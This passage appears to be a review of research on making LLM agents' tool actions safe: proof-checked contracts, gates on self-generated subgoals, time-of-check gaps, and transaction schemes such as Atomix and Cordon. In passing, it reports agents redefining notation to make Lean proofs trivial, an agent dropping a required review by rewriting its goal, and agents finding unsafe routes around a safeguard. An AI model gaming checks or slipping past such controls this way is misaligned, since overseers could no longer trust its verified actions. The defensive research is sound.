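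In the worst case, the others take their 10 just before the payment goes through. The payment is therefore admissible exactly when the balance is at least 110 at the start of the call.

If the agent sees a balance of 120, the balance n steps later could be as low as 120 − 10n. The proof works for n = 0 and n = 1 but fails for n = 2, because the balance might then be 100. The Airlock would reject that request even if nobody was about to withdraw anything, and the agent would have to work faster or pay less.

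Hidden information reduces the margin further. If the agent sees the balance only to the nearest ten, a reading of 120 could mean a balance of 115. The proof still works for n = 0, but after a single control step the balance might be 105. But if the others may only make deposits, an agent that sees exactly 120 can take as many steps as it needs.

The number n is measured in steps, not seconds. If a step takes twice as long as the model assumes, the others might withdraw 20 during that step, and the proof no longer covers what can happen.

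In this form, the airline rule's state would include the time and the scheduled departure, and the flight could leave in the model at 14:00. Suppose a control step and the cancellation each take up to 30 seconds. At 13:58 the agent could prove its obligation for n = 2, since the cancellation would finish by 13:59:30, but not for n = 3. Flights sometimes leave a few minutes early, so a careful modeler would set an earlier cutoff.

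Ciliberto and colleagues use hotel bookings to illustrate the distinction. A record that the hotel issued a confirmation remains true if the hotel later cancels, but a record that the room is booked may not. Soteria's log contains facts about past events, while the airline needs a fact about the current state.

### What the Airlock has to get right

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every instant after it starts, including during calls, whatever the agent requests. The theorem assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the tool models include everything that can happen, that the control step can keep the contract on its own, and that the Airlock runs as specified. For a compliant record to mean that the world is safe, the records must also stay accurate, the contract must express the protection the parties want, and the agent must have no other way to reach the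 tools. The agent need not be trustworthy, since the Airlock, like the bank's checker, examines only finished proofs.

The control step needs enough margin to intervene. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget B. If the bill is b, the jobs cost r per minute, and stopping them takes h minutes, the contract requires b + rh ≤ B. With a budget of 100, a rate of 2 and a shutdown time of 3 minutes, the bill can't exceed 94 while the jobs are running normally. The control step may wait 5 minutes before checking again only if the bill is at most 84. As with the limit on the water tank's inflow, the current check therefore also covers safety until the next one.

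The Airlock must also write the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited changes to notation in a Lean submission system. An agent can redefine a symbol, which changes its binding inside the proof itself and can make a difficult claim trivial. The agent can then submit a valid proof of the trivial claim.

The main theorem treats the Airlock's last reading and the start of the tool as simultaneous. In practice, microseconds pass between them. An appendix shows how to allow for a longer gap by adding whatever could happen during it to the model of the tool.

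The evidence for this design is almost entirely mathematical. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean and published the code, but the travel session is an illustration, and the paper reports no success rates or costs. It also does not establish whether agents can find the proofs before their requests expire. This matters because a larger n gives the agent more time but also makes the statement harder to prove, or false.

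### Proving an edited plan again

Agents on long tasks rarely keep their first plan. They split the work into subgoals, hand some of it to other agents and revise the rest when something fails. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats each of these changes to the plan as an action that needs permission.

In their example, a user asks an agent to find out why a software release failed. The agent may select an unreviewed version of the software and may direct public traffic to the selected version, but somebody must review the software between those two steps. After selecting the unreviewed version, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review. Each remaining action is on the list of permitted actions, but the gate rejects the new goal before the agent redirects any traffic.

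To make an edit, the agent must submit evidence, called a witness, that the new subgoal stays within the task the user approved. The witness has to establish that:

- every sequence of actions the subgoal allows is still permitted, given what the agent has already done;
- the subgoal uses no resources beyond those of the goal it serves, and drops none of its outstanding duties or safety conditions;
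- completing the subgoal counts toward that goal, and isn't an easier substitute;
- the evidence refers to the current versions of the policy and of the relevant state.

The gate compares the edit with each goal on the path from the new subgoal up to the original task. It needs to check the plan's other branches only if the edit combines their future actions with its own. If the agent tries to join two branches, checking each path separately isn't enough, because one branch might select the unreviewed version while the other redirects traffic, and each would be harmless without the other.

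For a join, the gate therefore goes through the possible orders of the two branches' actions. Two branches of five actions each have up to 252 orders, and two branches of ten have up to 184,756. Unlike Owicki and Gries, Zhu and Wang accept this kind of enumeration. They limit the method to small, finite task descriptions, and the gate blocks the edit if it can't reach a decision.

An unchanged plan may also need new evidence. If the policy or the relevant state changes version, the gate suspends the work until the agent obtains authorization again. The gate checks the versions before every protected action, performing the check and the action as one atomic step. This works like DynamoDB's conditional write, except that the agent can't retry the same action with only the new version number. In the airline example, a departure would change the version of the flight's status and block the cancellation,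 provided the airline's system lets the gate compare the version and cancel in a single operation.

Zhu and Wang treat that operation as a trusted part of the system, along with the source of the version numbers, the approved task description, the checker, the stored receipts and the program that translates tool calls into the checker's vocabulary. The gate can't stop actions that reach the outside world by another route.

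Zhu and Wang tested the design on 48 pairs of workflows, each with a harmless version and one that drifted beyond the approved task. The gate prevented every forbidden state in the drifted versions and let all 48 harmless ones finish. Because these tests have known right answers, the perfect score shows that the mechanism works as intended, but it doesn't predict how often a language model would complete its work under such a gate. To measure overhead, they timed 30,000 operations on representative cases. They caution that their separate scaling tests describe a small, finite setup, not performance in production.

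The most useful comparison is with a checker that had the complete history of actions and the agent's planned continuations. It blocked every forbidden sequence, but in 11 cases it allowed operations that broke a resource limit, relied on outdated evidence or lacked the evidence for a join. Even a complete history of actions doesn't show that a fact established earlier has expired, and Soteria's airline rule has the same weakness.

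### Whole plans and single actions

Verifying one action at a time keeps the premises current but can leave the agent unable to finish its task. Suppose the travel agent needs three nights and books the first two at 1,000 euros each. Both calls stay within the 2,000-euro budget, and the Airlock would accept valid proofs for both, but no money is left for the third night. A verifier that examines the whole plan can require enough money for all three nights before the agent books the first.

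*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a study of customer-service agents in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding rests on one study.

Verifying a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. He et al. tested this on the airline tasks by adding Soteria's parts one at a time. Verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the run-time monitor then eliminated violations and raised the success rate from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the verified plan, but this also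 blocks harmless extras such as looking up a second reservation.

There is a good case for verifying the plan early, when the agent can still choose another, and then rechecking before each action any premises that could have become false. The second check has to examine the world itself, not just the log. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) partly meets this requirement with a planner that commits to a plan only on the basis of observed facts, never on a model's guesses. If the planner needs five observations and each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the plan is at least 95% likely to be feasible. But the facts have to be correct when the planner commits, and its update rule only adds facts, so it can't remove one that has since become false.

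### Tools that change after review

All these proofs rely on descriptions of what the tools do. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a case where such a description stopped being true. An unofficial package called postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every message to an outside address.

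A proof about this tool could have been flawless and still relied on a false assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues give a simple model of a sending tool, in which a call to send document d to recipient r can add only the pair (d, r) to the record of disclosures. The agent then only has to prove that r may receive d. After the update, each call also disclosed d to somebody else, so the theorem's assumption that the model covers everything the tool does was no longer true, but nothing in the proof depended on the version number.

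*Version pinning* means continuing to use the exact version somebody reviewed, usually by recording its content hash and refusing anything else. An agent pinned to version 1.0.15 would never have run the new line. The Airlock uses the same idea when both parties verify its running software before signing, and when they fix the model and prompt that will rate the hotels. But pinning applies only to software the user controls, so it wouldn't stop a payment provider from adding a fee of 25 on its own servers. A pinned version also misses security fixes, so somebody has to review updates and redo the proofs that depend on them.

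Run-time checks of results can catch some changes on the provider's side. Soteria compares each result with the tool's description and stops the whole task if they don't match, on the grounds that the proof can no longer be trusted. Suppose the payment tool returns the new balance. According to its description, the balance should be 120 − 100 = 20, but the tool returns −5 because of the fee, so Soteria stops. The check comes too late to prevent the first faulty payment, but it prevents a second.

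The same check would probably have missed the blind copies, because the sender would have received an ordinary confirmation and a monitor that reads only the tool's own reports can't detect an effect the tool leaves out. The user would need either an independent source, such as the mail provider's list of recipients, or a mail account that refuses to send to unapproved addresses. Only the restricted account would have prevented the first disclosure.

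If a call fails, such as when the network times out, Soteria returns the error to the model, which can try again. That is fine for looking up a reservation, but a payment may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived, so trying again could pay twice. The payment module in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record after a timeout, so a second attempt must fit within the budget that would remain if the first had succeeded.

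## Measured gaps in language-model agents, and transactions to close them

Zhu and Wang's gate compares versions and acts in one atomic step, but most language-model agents run without such a gate. They also leave an unusually long time between checking data and acting on it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model reasons for seconds or minutes between tool calls that finish in milliseconds. Other programs may change the same data several times before the agent acts.

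### The time between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench for *Mind the Gap*. It has 66 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They took the tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and dropped those that needed fewer than two tool calls. They labelled a task vulnerable if one call in its reference sequence of tool calls reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it staying the same. Fifty-six of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

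The label means that a failure is possible. Nobody changed the calendar during the labelling, and the count doesn't measure how likely a change is or how much harm it would do.

They then tried three defenses with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. Most requests were so explicit that the agent had little choice of tools.

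The second defense was an automatic detector. GPT-4o read the tool descriptions and labelled every ordered pair of tools that could form a risky check and use, and a monitor stopped the agent whenever one of those pairs came up. The detector caught 25% of the vulnerable cases on the reference sequences and 14% on the sequences that the agent planned for itself. The people who labelled the tasks had also looked at the request and the plan. Reading a calendar and then sending a message is risky only if the message relies on the calendar, and the tool descriptions don't contain that information.

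The third defense, *tool fusing*, combines two calls into one tool, so the second call runs without waiting for the model to interpret the first result. In the Slack environment, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. If harmful changes arrive at random, the risk of one landing between the calls falls by a factor of about 24.

Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tool atomic, but it probably isn't, because a 0.07-second window remains. Somebody can still post or delete a message between the calls unless Slack itself prevents this. Fusing also stops the model from thinking about the first result before the second call. That is fine for "read the balance and pay if it is at least 100", which a programmer can write into the tool, but not for "read the complaint and decide whether to refund the customer". The fuser also relies on the detector to find pairs of calls,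 so at a 14% detection rate, about 47 of the 55 vulnerable plans would keep their original windows.

The paper reports that vulnerabilities in executed runs fell from 12% to 8% when all three defenses were used together. This is hard to reconcile with its other results. If the percentages are of all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell from eight to five, yet a manual check had found 55 of the agent's 66 plans (83%) vulnerable. The paper doesn't explain how it counted the 12%. The figure may count only the runs the detector flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. In that case, the number of vulnerable runs could be much higher both with and without the defenses. Either way, a difference of three runs is weak evidence that the combination works. The timing result is more reliable, although a newer model might detect more of the risky pairs, and one that reasons for longer would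 start with a wider window.

### Pages that change while the agent is thinking

Jiang and colleagues did change the environment during the window. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine staged web pages that change on a fixed schedule, and they added five cases on real sites. The changes are of three kinds:

- **Layout.** A subscription box covers the link the agent meant to click, or a rotating advertisement moves on to the next one.
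- **Data.** An agent may buy a ticket for up to $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 while it is deciding.
- **Expiry.** A one-time password or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) runs out before the agent submits it.

Of the ten open-source agents tested, seven failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

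Those three agents act on page elements instead of screen positions. A click at a position hits whatever is there when the click arrives, whereas an agent that names the "Continue reading" button reaches it even if it has moved. If the button has gone, the click usually fails harmlessly. The agent Midscene can read the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every layout case, so reading the structure is not enough unless the agent also acts on the element.

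Naming the element didn't help with the ticket because the binding hadn't changed. "Buy" was still the right button, but the premise "the price is at most $600" had become false. This is a good reason to treat bindings and premises separately.

The staged cases show what can happen but don't measure how often it does, because their schedules put the change at a point where a slow agent is likely to miss it. The cases on real sites are better evidence that such changes occur naturally. In two of those five, however, the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and its answer counted as a failure if the price had moved by the time it answered. Those prices change every few seconds, so a person reading them aloud might fail too.

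### Validation before each browser action

Jiang and colleagues also tested a defense on an agent that had failed all 14 cases. When the agent observes a page, the defense starts recording changes to the page's structure, text and layout, but ignores purely cosmetic ones such as a new background color. Just before the agent acts, the defense checks the record. If it contains any changes, the defense cancels the action and alerts the user; otherwise the action goes ahead.

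Each case ran ten times and counted as a failure if any run went wrong. With the check, the failure rate fell from 100% to 0%. Telling the agent to watch for page changes made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds the model typically spent thinking.

Since the check and the click are still separate operations, a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains. Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the page during that gap. They estimated that the agent took 10 to 15 seconds to plan, and timed their page changes to match. If planning times were spread evenly over that five-second range, the best-timed change would succeed 0.13/5 = 2.6% of the time. But changes at a fixed 13 seconds succeeded only twice in 1,000 trials, and changes at random times succeeded three times. That rate is low for one visit, but a popular malicious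 site would get many attempts.

The 0% figure counts only wrong actions, so an agent that never acts would also score 0%. On a page where a price changes every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to choose an action will probably find a change in the record every time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary interruptions, but they don't report how many tasks the protected agent finished.

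The defense also monitors only the page. If the airline raises the fare on its server while the open page still shows $500, the defense has no change to record. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a condition, such as a summary of the relevant part of the page, and carry out the click only if the condition still holds. This would work like a conditional write and close the 0.13-second gap. But to catch a fare change that hasn't reached the page, the airline's server would have to test the condition.

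### Two agents and one seat

A transaction could protect a whole sequence of reading, thinking and writing. It would need to record what data the agent read, prevent or detect changes to that data while the agent thinks, and keep the agent's unfinished work from affecting anyone else. Databases have done this for decades, but their transactions usually last milliseconds.

Suppose two agents, A and B, both find that seat 14C is the last one free on a flight. A spends 20 seconds planning before it books the seat, and B spends 30. If the airline's system keeps only the latest booking, B's booking overwrites A's and both passengers believe they have the seat.

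With *two-phase locking*, an agent takes a shared lock on whatever it reads and an exclusive lock on whatever it writes, and holds them all until it finishes. A and B can both hold a shared lock on the seat. When A tries to book, it has to wait for B to release its lock, and when B later tries to book, it has to wait for A. This is a deadlock, and the system must make one of them give up. If the agents instead take an exclusive lock before reading, B waits 20 seconds and then finds that the seat is gone. That gives the right result but blocks anyone who only wants to look at the seat.

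*Optimistic concurrency control*, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, lets both agents work without locks. Each agent's writes stay in a private buffer until it finishes. The system then checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If nothing has, the system installs the writes in the same atomic step as the check. Otherwise, the agent starts again. A books the seat after 20 seconds. B fails the check after 30 seconds, rereads the seat and finds it taken. The main difference from DynamoDB's version check is that this check covers everything the agent read, not just the record it wants to change.

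An agent loses more work than a database when it has to start again. If conflicting changes arrive at random at a rate λ and an attempt takes time w, the attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λw), so the agent needs e^(λw) attempts on average. With one conflict every ten minutes, a 20-millisecond transaction almost always succeeds at the first attempt, but a 5-minute task needs about 1.6 attempts and a 30-minute task about 20. Agents also read widely, which exposes them to more conflicts. If B has read the whole seat map, a booking for any seat on the plane cancels its work.

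*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locking and optimistic control on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. Without coordination, only 13% of trials gave a correct result. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one at a time. Optimistic control restarted 0.95 times per trial, was slightly slower than running them one at a time, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

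Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found lower overhead for an optimistic method, with about 8% more tokens on one workload and no clear difference elsewhere. Locking took up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies probably differ because a conflict in Khan's undoes only a single cycle of reading, generating and writing, while Lyu and colleagues restarted the agent's entire task. Short transactions therefore take much less work to retry, but they protect less. If an agent checks the seat in one transaction and books it in the next, there is still a gap between the check and the booking.

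### Undoing a booking, or repairing it

Suppose A books the seat and then can't find a hotel. A database would *roll back* the transaction, restoring the old state before any other transaction could see the booking. The airline has already confirmed the seat, though, so A can only cancel it. Canceling is *compensation*, a later action meant to offset the first. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed *sagas*, which divide a long transaction into steps, each with a compensating step to run if a later step fails.

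Compensation doesn't undo everything. The airline may keep a fee. While A held the seat, B may have seen that the flight was full and bought a train ticket. B's check was correct until A cancelled, so compensating for one agent's failure can open a gap for another.

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses compensation but is designed to avoid restarting agents. It ranks agents when they begin, and the final result should be the same as if they had run one at a time in that order. If A ranks first and books the seat, CoAgent notifies B, which decides whether the change affects its plan. B needs a different flight but can keep the hotel research it has done.

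The ranking stops agents from reacting to each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while another must set y to half of x. If both revise their work after every change, the numbers keep shrinking. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and they stop. If writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes and reapplies them. Before acting, each tool has to save the data needed to do this, for example by copying a database before deleting it.

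Compared with running agents one at a time, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% on correctness. However, its guarantee holds only if a notified agent correctly judges which parts of its plan the change affects. In tests with a cheap model, agents misjudged the relevance of 5% of notifications. That error rate may be acceptable for a draft that somebody will review, but it is risky for a payment.

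### Atomix: holding effects until earlier work is finished

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, separate calling a tool from making its effect final. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The transaction goes as follows:

1. Atomix gives the transaction a number that fixes its place in the order.
2. Every tool call passes through an adapter, a small piece of code that names the resources involved and classifies the effect. Reservations are reversible, so they run at once. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent only that it is in a queue.
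3. When all the calls have returned, the program coordinating the agents seals the transaction. Atomix accepts no further reads or effects after this.
4. Atomix waits until every earlier transaction that touches the same resources has finished.
5. It compares the current version of each resource with the version the agent read. If any has changed, it aborts the transaction and schedules a retry.
6. A developer can add a further test here, such as a spending rule.
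7. If everything passes, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If not, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

The waiting rule uses a *frontier* for each resource, a marker of how far earlier work on it has progressed. A transaction numbered e may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r it touched.

In the seat example, suppose A has number 1, B has number 2, and both read the seat at version 7. A commits and the version becomes 8. B now passes step 4 but fails step 5, so B never emails its customer to confirm a seat that A has taken. Step 4 alone would have let B through, because it only checks that A has finished and doesn't check whether B's information is still correct.

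Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four agents changing retail orders. In one setup, some agents tried to cancel an order while others changed its address. In the other, each agent had its own order. A short pause simulated the model's thinking time.

| Method | Conflicting changes per run, same order | Average wait, same order (ms) | Average wait, different orders (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
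| No coordination | 4.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock during each call | 4.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock for the whole task | 0 | 112.3 | 44.9 |
| Optimistic control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Locking each call separately was almost useless because it leaves the time the agent spends thinking between calls unprotected. Like the DynamoDB Enactors' transactions, it makes the update atomic but does not include the check. Locking the whole task worked but made agents wait even when their orders were unrelated. Mohammadi and colleagues fault optimistic control for rejecting conflicting writes, but Atomix also aborts and retries when a read is out of date, so the two may differ less than that comparison suggests.

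To test irreversible effects, the researchers ran 500 trials in which the transaction failed and the email should not have been sent. Atomix sent no emails, a saga sent 400 because no later step can unsend an email, and an agent without any protection sent all 500. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid transactions. Two older methods did equally well after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool. This code took about 50 lines per tool for one method and about 30 for the other, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

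A combined test added random tool failures to the conflicts and emails. With failures in 10% of calls, 84% of Atomix's runs finished without an error, compared with 82% for optimistic control and 81% for locking the whole task. These differences are not statistically significant. Atomix seems to match the best alternative on each problem but is not clearly safer than all of them. Its main advantages are less waiting and less code. It added about 8 microseconds to a step, negligible next to a tool call.

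The results depend on correct adapters. When the researchers made an adapter name too few resources, 66 of 200 trials ended with conflicting changes. In a separate version of the email test, misclassifying the email as reversible let 300 of 500 emails go out. Naming too many resources only causes delays. The coordinating program must also move the frontiers correctly. When it moved them too early, all 200 trials went wrong, and when it didn't move them at all, nothing could commit. An agent that hangs can hold up every agent behind it until the coordinating program stops waiting for it.

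Atomix's version numbers also go up only when a transaction commits through Atomix. If a passenger books seat 14C by telephone, B's version check still passes. The adapter could read the seat again from the airline just before the commit, but the seat could still be taken between that read and the commit. Holding back an email can make the problem worse here, since the email goes out later than it would without Atomix.

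### Cordon: validating the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back effects for a different reason. Every step in a task can look harmless even when the combination isn't. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it, writes a note and prepares a Slack message. A check on the message alone may not reveal that the summary came from the secret.

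Cordon has three phases. In the *prepare* phase, it writes file changes to a private copy of the workspace, which the agent sees as if it were the real one, and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each file change and message. In the *validate* phase, it checks the changes, outward actions and records together against the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policy. It then either *commits*, copying the changes to the real workspace and releasing the messages, or *aborts*, discarding both. A person may have to approve a particular message before Cordon releases it.

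Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action every time. Safeguards modelled on existing products blocked the action before it happened in 14 workflows, and Cordon did so in all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of violation Cordon's rules describe, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the mechanism works. On two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

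The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every request and 23.6 seconds when the reviewer rejected the risky ones, since a rejection ends the task early. Undoing a failed step took about 4 milliseconds. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control system, typically left 73 differences behind, because Git ignores files it isn't tracking.

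Cordon checks the agent's permissions at validation, so a permission withdrawn during the task no longer counts. But none of its nine conditions for committing requires the data the agent read to still be current. Suppose the payment agent reads a balance of 120, puts a payment of 100 in the outbox and waits for approval while somebody withdraws 50. Unless the policy includes a fresh balance check, Cordon will release the payment as soon as the reviewer approves it. The approval covers the right payee and amount, but waiting for it leaves more time for the balance to change.

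Atomix and Cordon would therefore complement each other. Atomix's version check would catch the withdrawal if it were made through Atomix, but Atomix would send the Slack message containing the secret unless it had a suitable extra test.

### Agents that share documents and code

Agents working on the same document need to see each other's progress, so they can't be completely isolated. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes choosing the degree of isolation to suit the work. Agents summarizing unrelated documents can each have exclusive access to their own. Agents writing one document together work on separate branches, exchange intermediate results from time to time and merge their changes, as programmers do with Git. Agents trying competing solutions work in completely separate environments, and the system keeps only the best result.

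Under their definition, agents working at the same time are isolated if the changes that survive are ones the chosen policy could have produced. Isolation has to cover more than files, because an agent can also pick up outdated information from a prompt, a shared memory or another agent's draft.

Tests of their data-analysis system, ACID-Agent, support only part of this proposal. The system scored 90.0% on one group of tasks with isolation and 78.3% without it. But the isolation kept an agent's own failed attempts out of its workspace and memory. The test didn't involve several agents editing the same document, so it provides little evidence about whether the branching scheme works.

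A known weakness of merging branches is that the result can contain edits that contradict each other. Suppose one agent changes the date of a conference on page 1 of a program while another uses the old date to write the travel instructions on page 5. A line-by-line merge accepts both edits because they don't overlap. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in code, where one agent renames a function while another writes a new file that calls it by its old name. The combined program fails even though each agent did its job correctly.

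Developers of coding agents often avoid locks by dividing up the files. According to Lyu and colleagues, Claude Code's agent teams instruct parallel agents to work on separate sets of files. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's work, but not from relying on outdated versions of files they only read. Lyu and colleagues observed such a failure on a live server cluster. One agent was replacing a faulty software image while another copied it into a new test deployment. The agents never wrote to the same object, and both reported success, but the copy still had the fault.

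Separate working copies help somewhat. Yang and colleagues cite a system called CAID, which scored 63.3% when each agent had its own copy and 55.5% when they shared one. A single agent scored 57.2%, slightly better than multiple agents sharing a copy. Simpler overwriting errors also still occur in released software. Khan reproduced one from an open issue in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application, in which one update silently erased another.

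### Emails, payments and services without conditions

Transactions are most useful when every change passes through the same system. The gap is harder to close when an agent sends an irreversible action to an outside service that doesn't let the agent require that the checked state still holds.

Suppose an agent pays the rent through a landlord's website, on the premise that this month's rent is still unpaid. A flatmate can pay through the same website, which has no version numbers and accepts any payment that arrives. Atomix could hold the agent's payment until all the other agents had finished their work, but the flatmate isn't one of those agents. CoAgent refuses an irreversible call until every agent of lower rank has committed, which causes some delay and still doesn't account for the flatmate's payment. The agent can reload the page just before paying, but the flatmate could still pay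 in the short gap between the reload and the agent's payment.

It may instead be possible to keep the premise from changing. The flatmates could agree that only the agent pays, or give it the only login. This takes no new software, but it depends on people keeping to the agreement.

Some services offer a reservation step, like the bank's hold on the account. An airline may keep a seat for a customer who hasn't paid yet, but the agent must decide before the hold expires. Mohammadi and colleagues tested a general version of this, *try-confirm-cancel*, which was one of two methods that matched Atomix on unwanted emails. Try-confirm-cancel needs either support from the service or special code for each tool.

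Many payment services also accept an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, so it is safe to retry after a lost confirmation. The key could also work as a limited conditional write. If both payers made it from the address and the month, the service would treat the second payment as a repeat of the first. But two programs written separately will rarely choose the same key. Most of Atomix's sample keys include the transaction's own identity, so two agents paying the same bill would produce different keys.

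An email is easier to hold back than a payment, because a few minutes' delay seldom matters. It is harder to correct, because a refund returns the money but a second email only adds to what the recipient has already read. The agent can reduce the damage by writing only what will remain true. If the airline later changes the aircraft, "The airline confirmed seat 14C at 14:00" is still correct, but "you will be in seat 14C" may not be. Ciliberto and colleagues drew the same distinction between a hotel's confirmation and the booking itself.

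If Cordon crashes after sending a message but before recording the reply, it can't determine whether the message arrived. It resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise leaves the case for somebody to review. For a payment, this is safer than guessing, though the payment may be late.

No program placed between the agent and its tools can make two irreversible actions atomic. Atomix releases them one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it reports which one went through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that only a commit protocol supported by the services themselves would remove this problem. Without one, the order of the actions matters. An agent that has to pay the rent and email the landlord that it has paid should pay first. It can retry the email if that fails, whereas if it emailed first and the payment failed, the landlord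 would have a message about money that never arrived.
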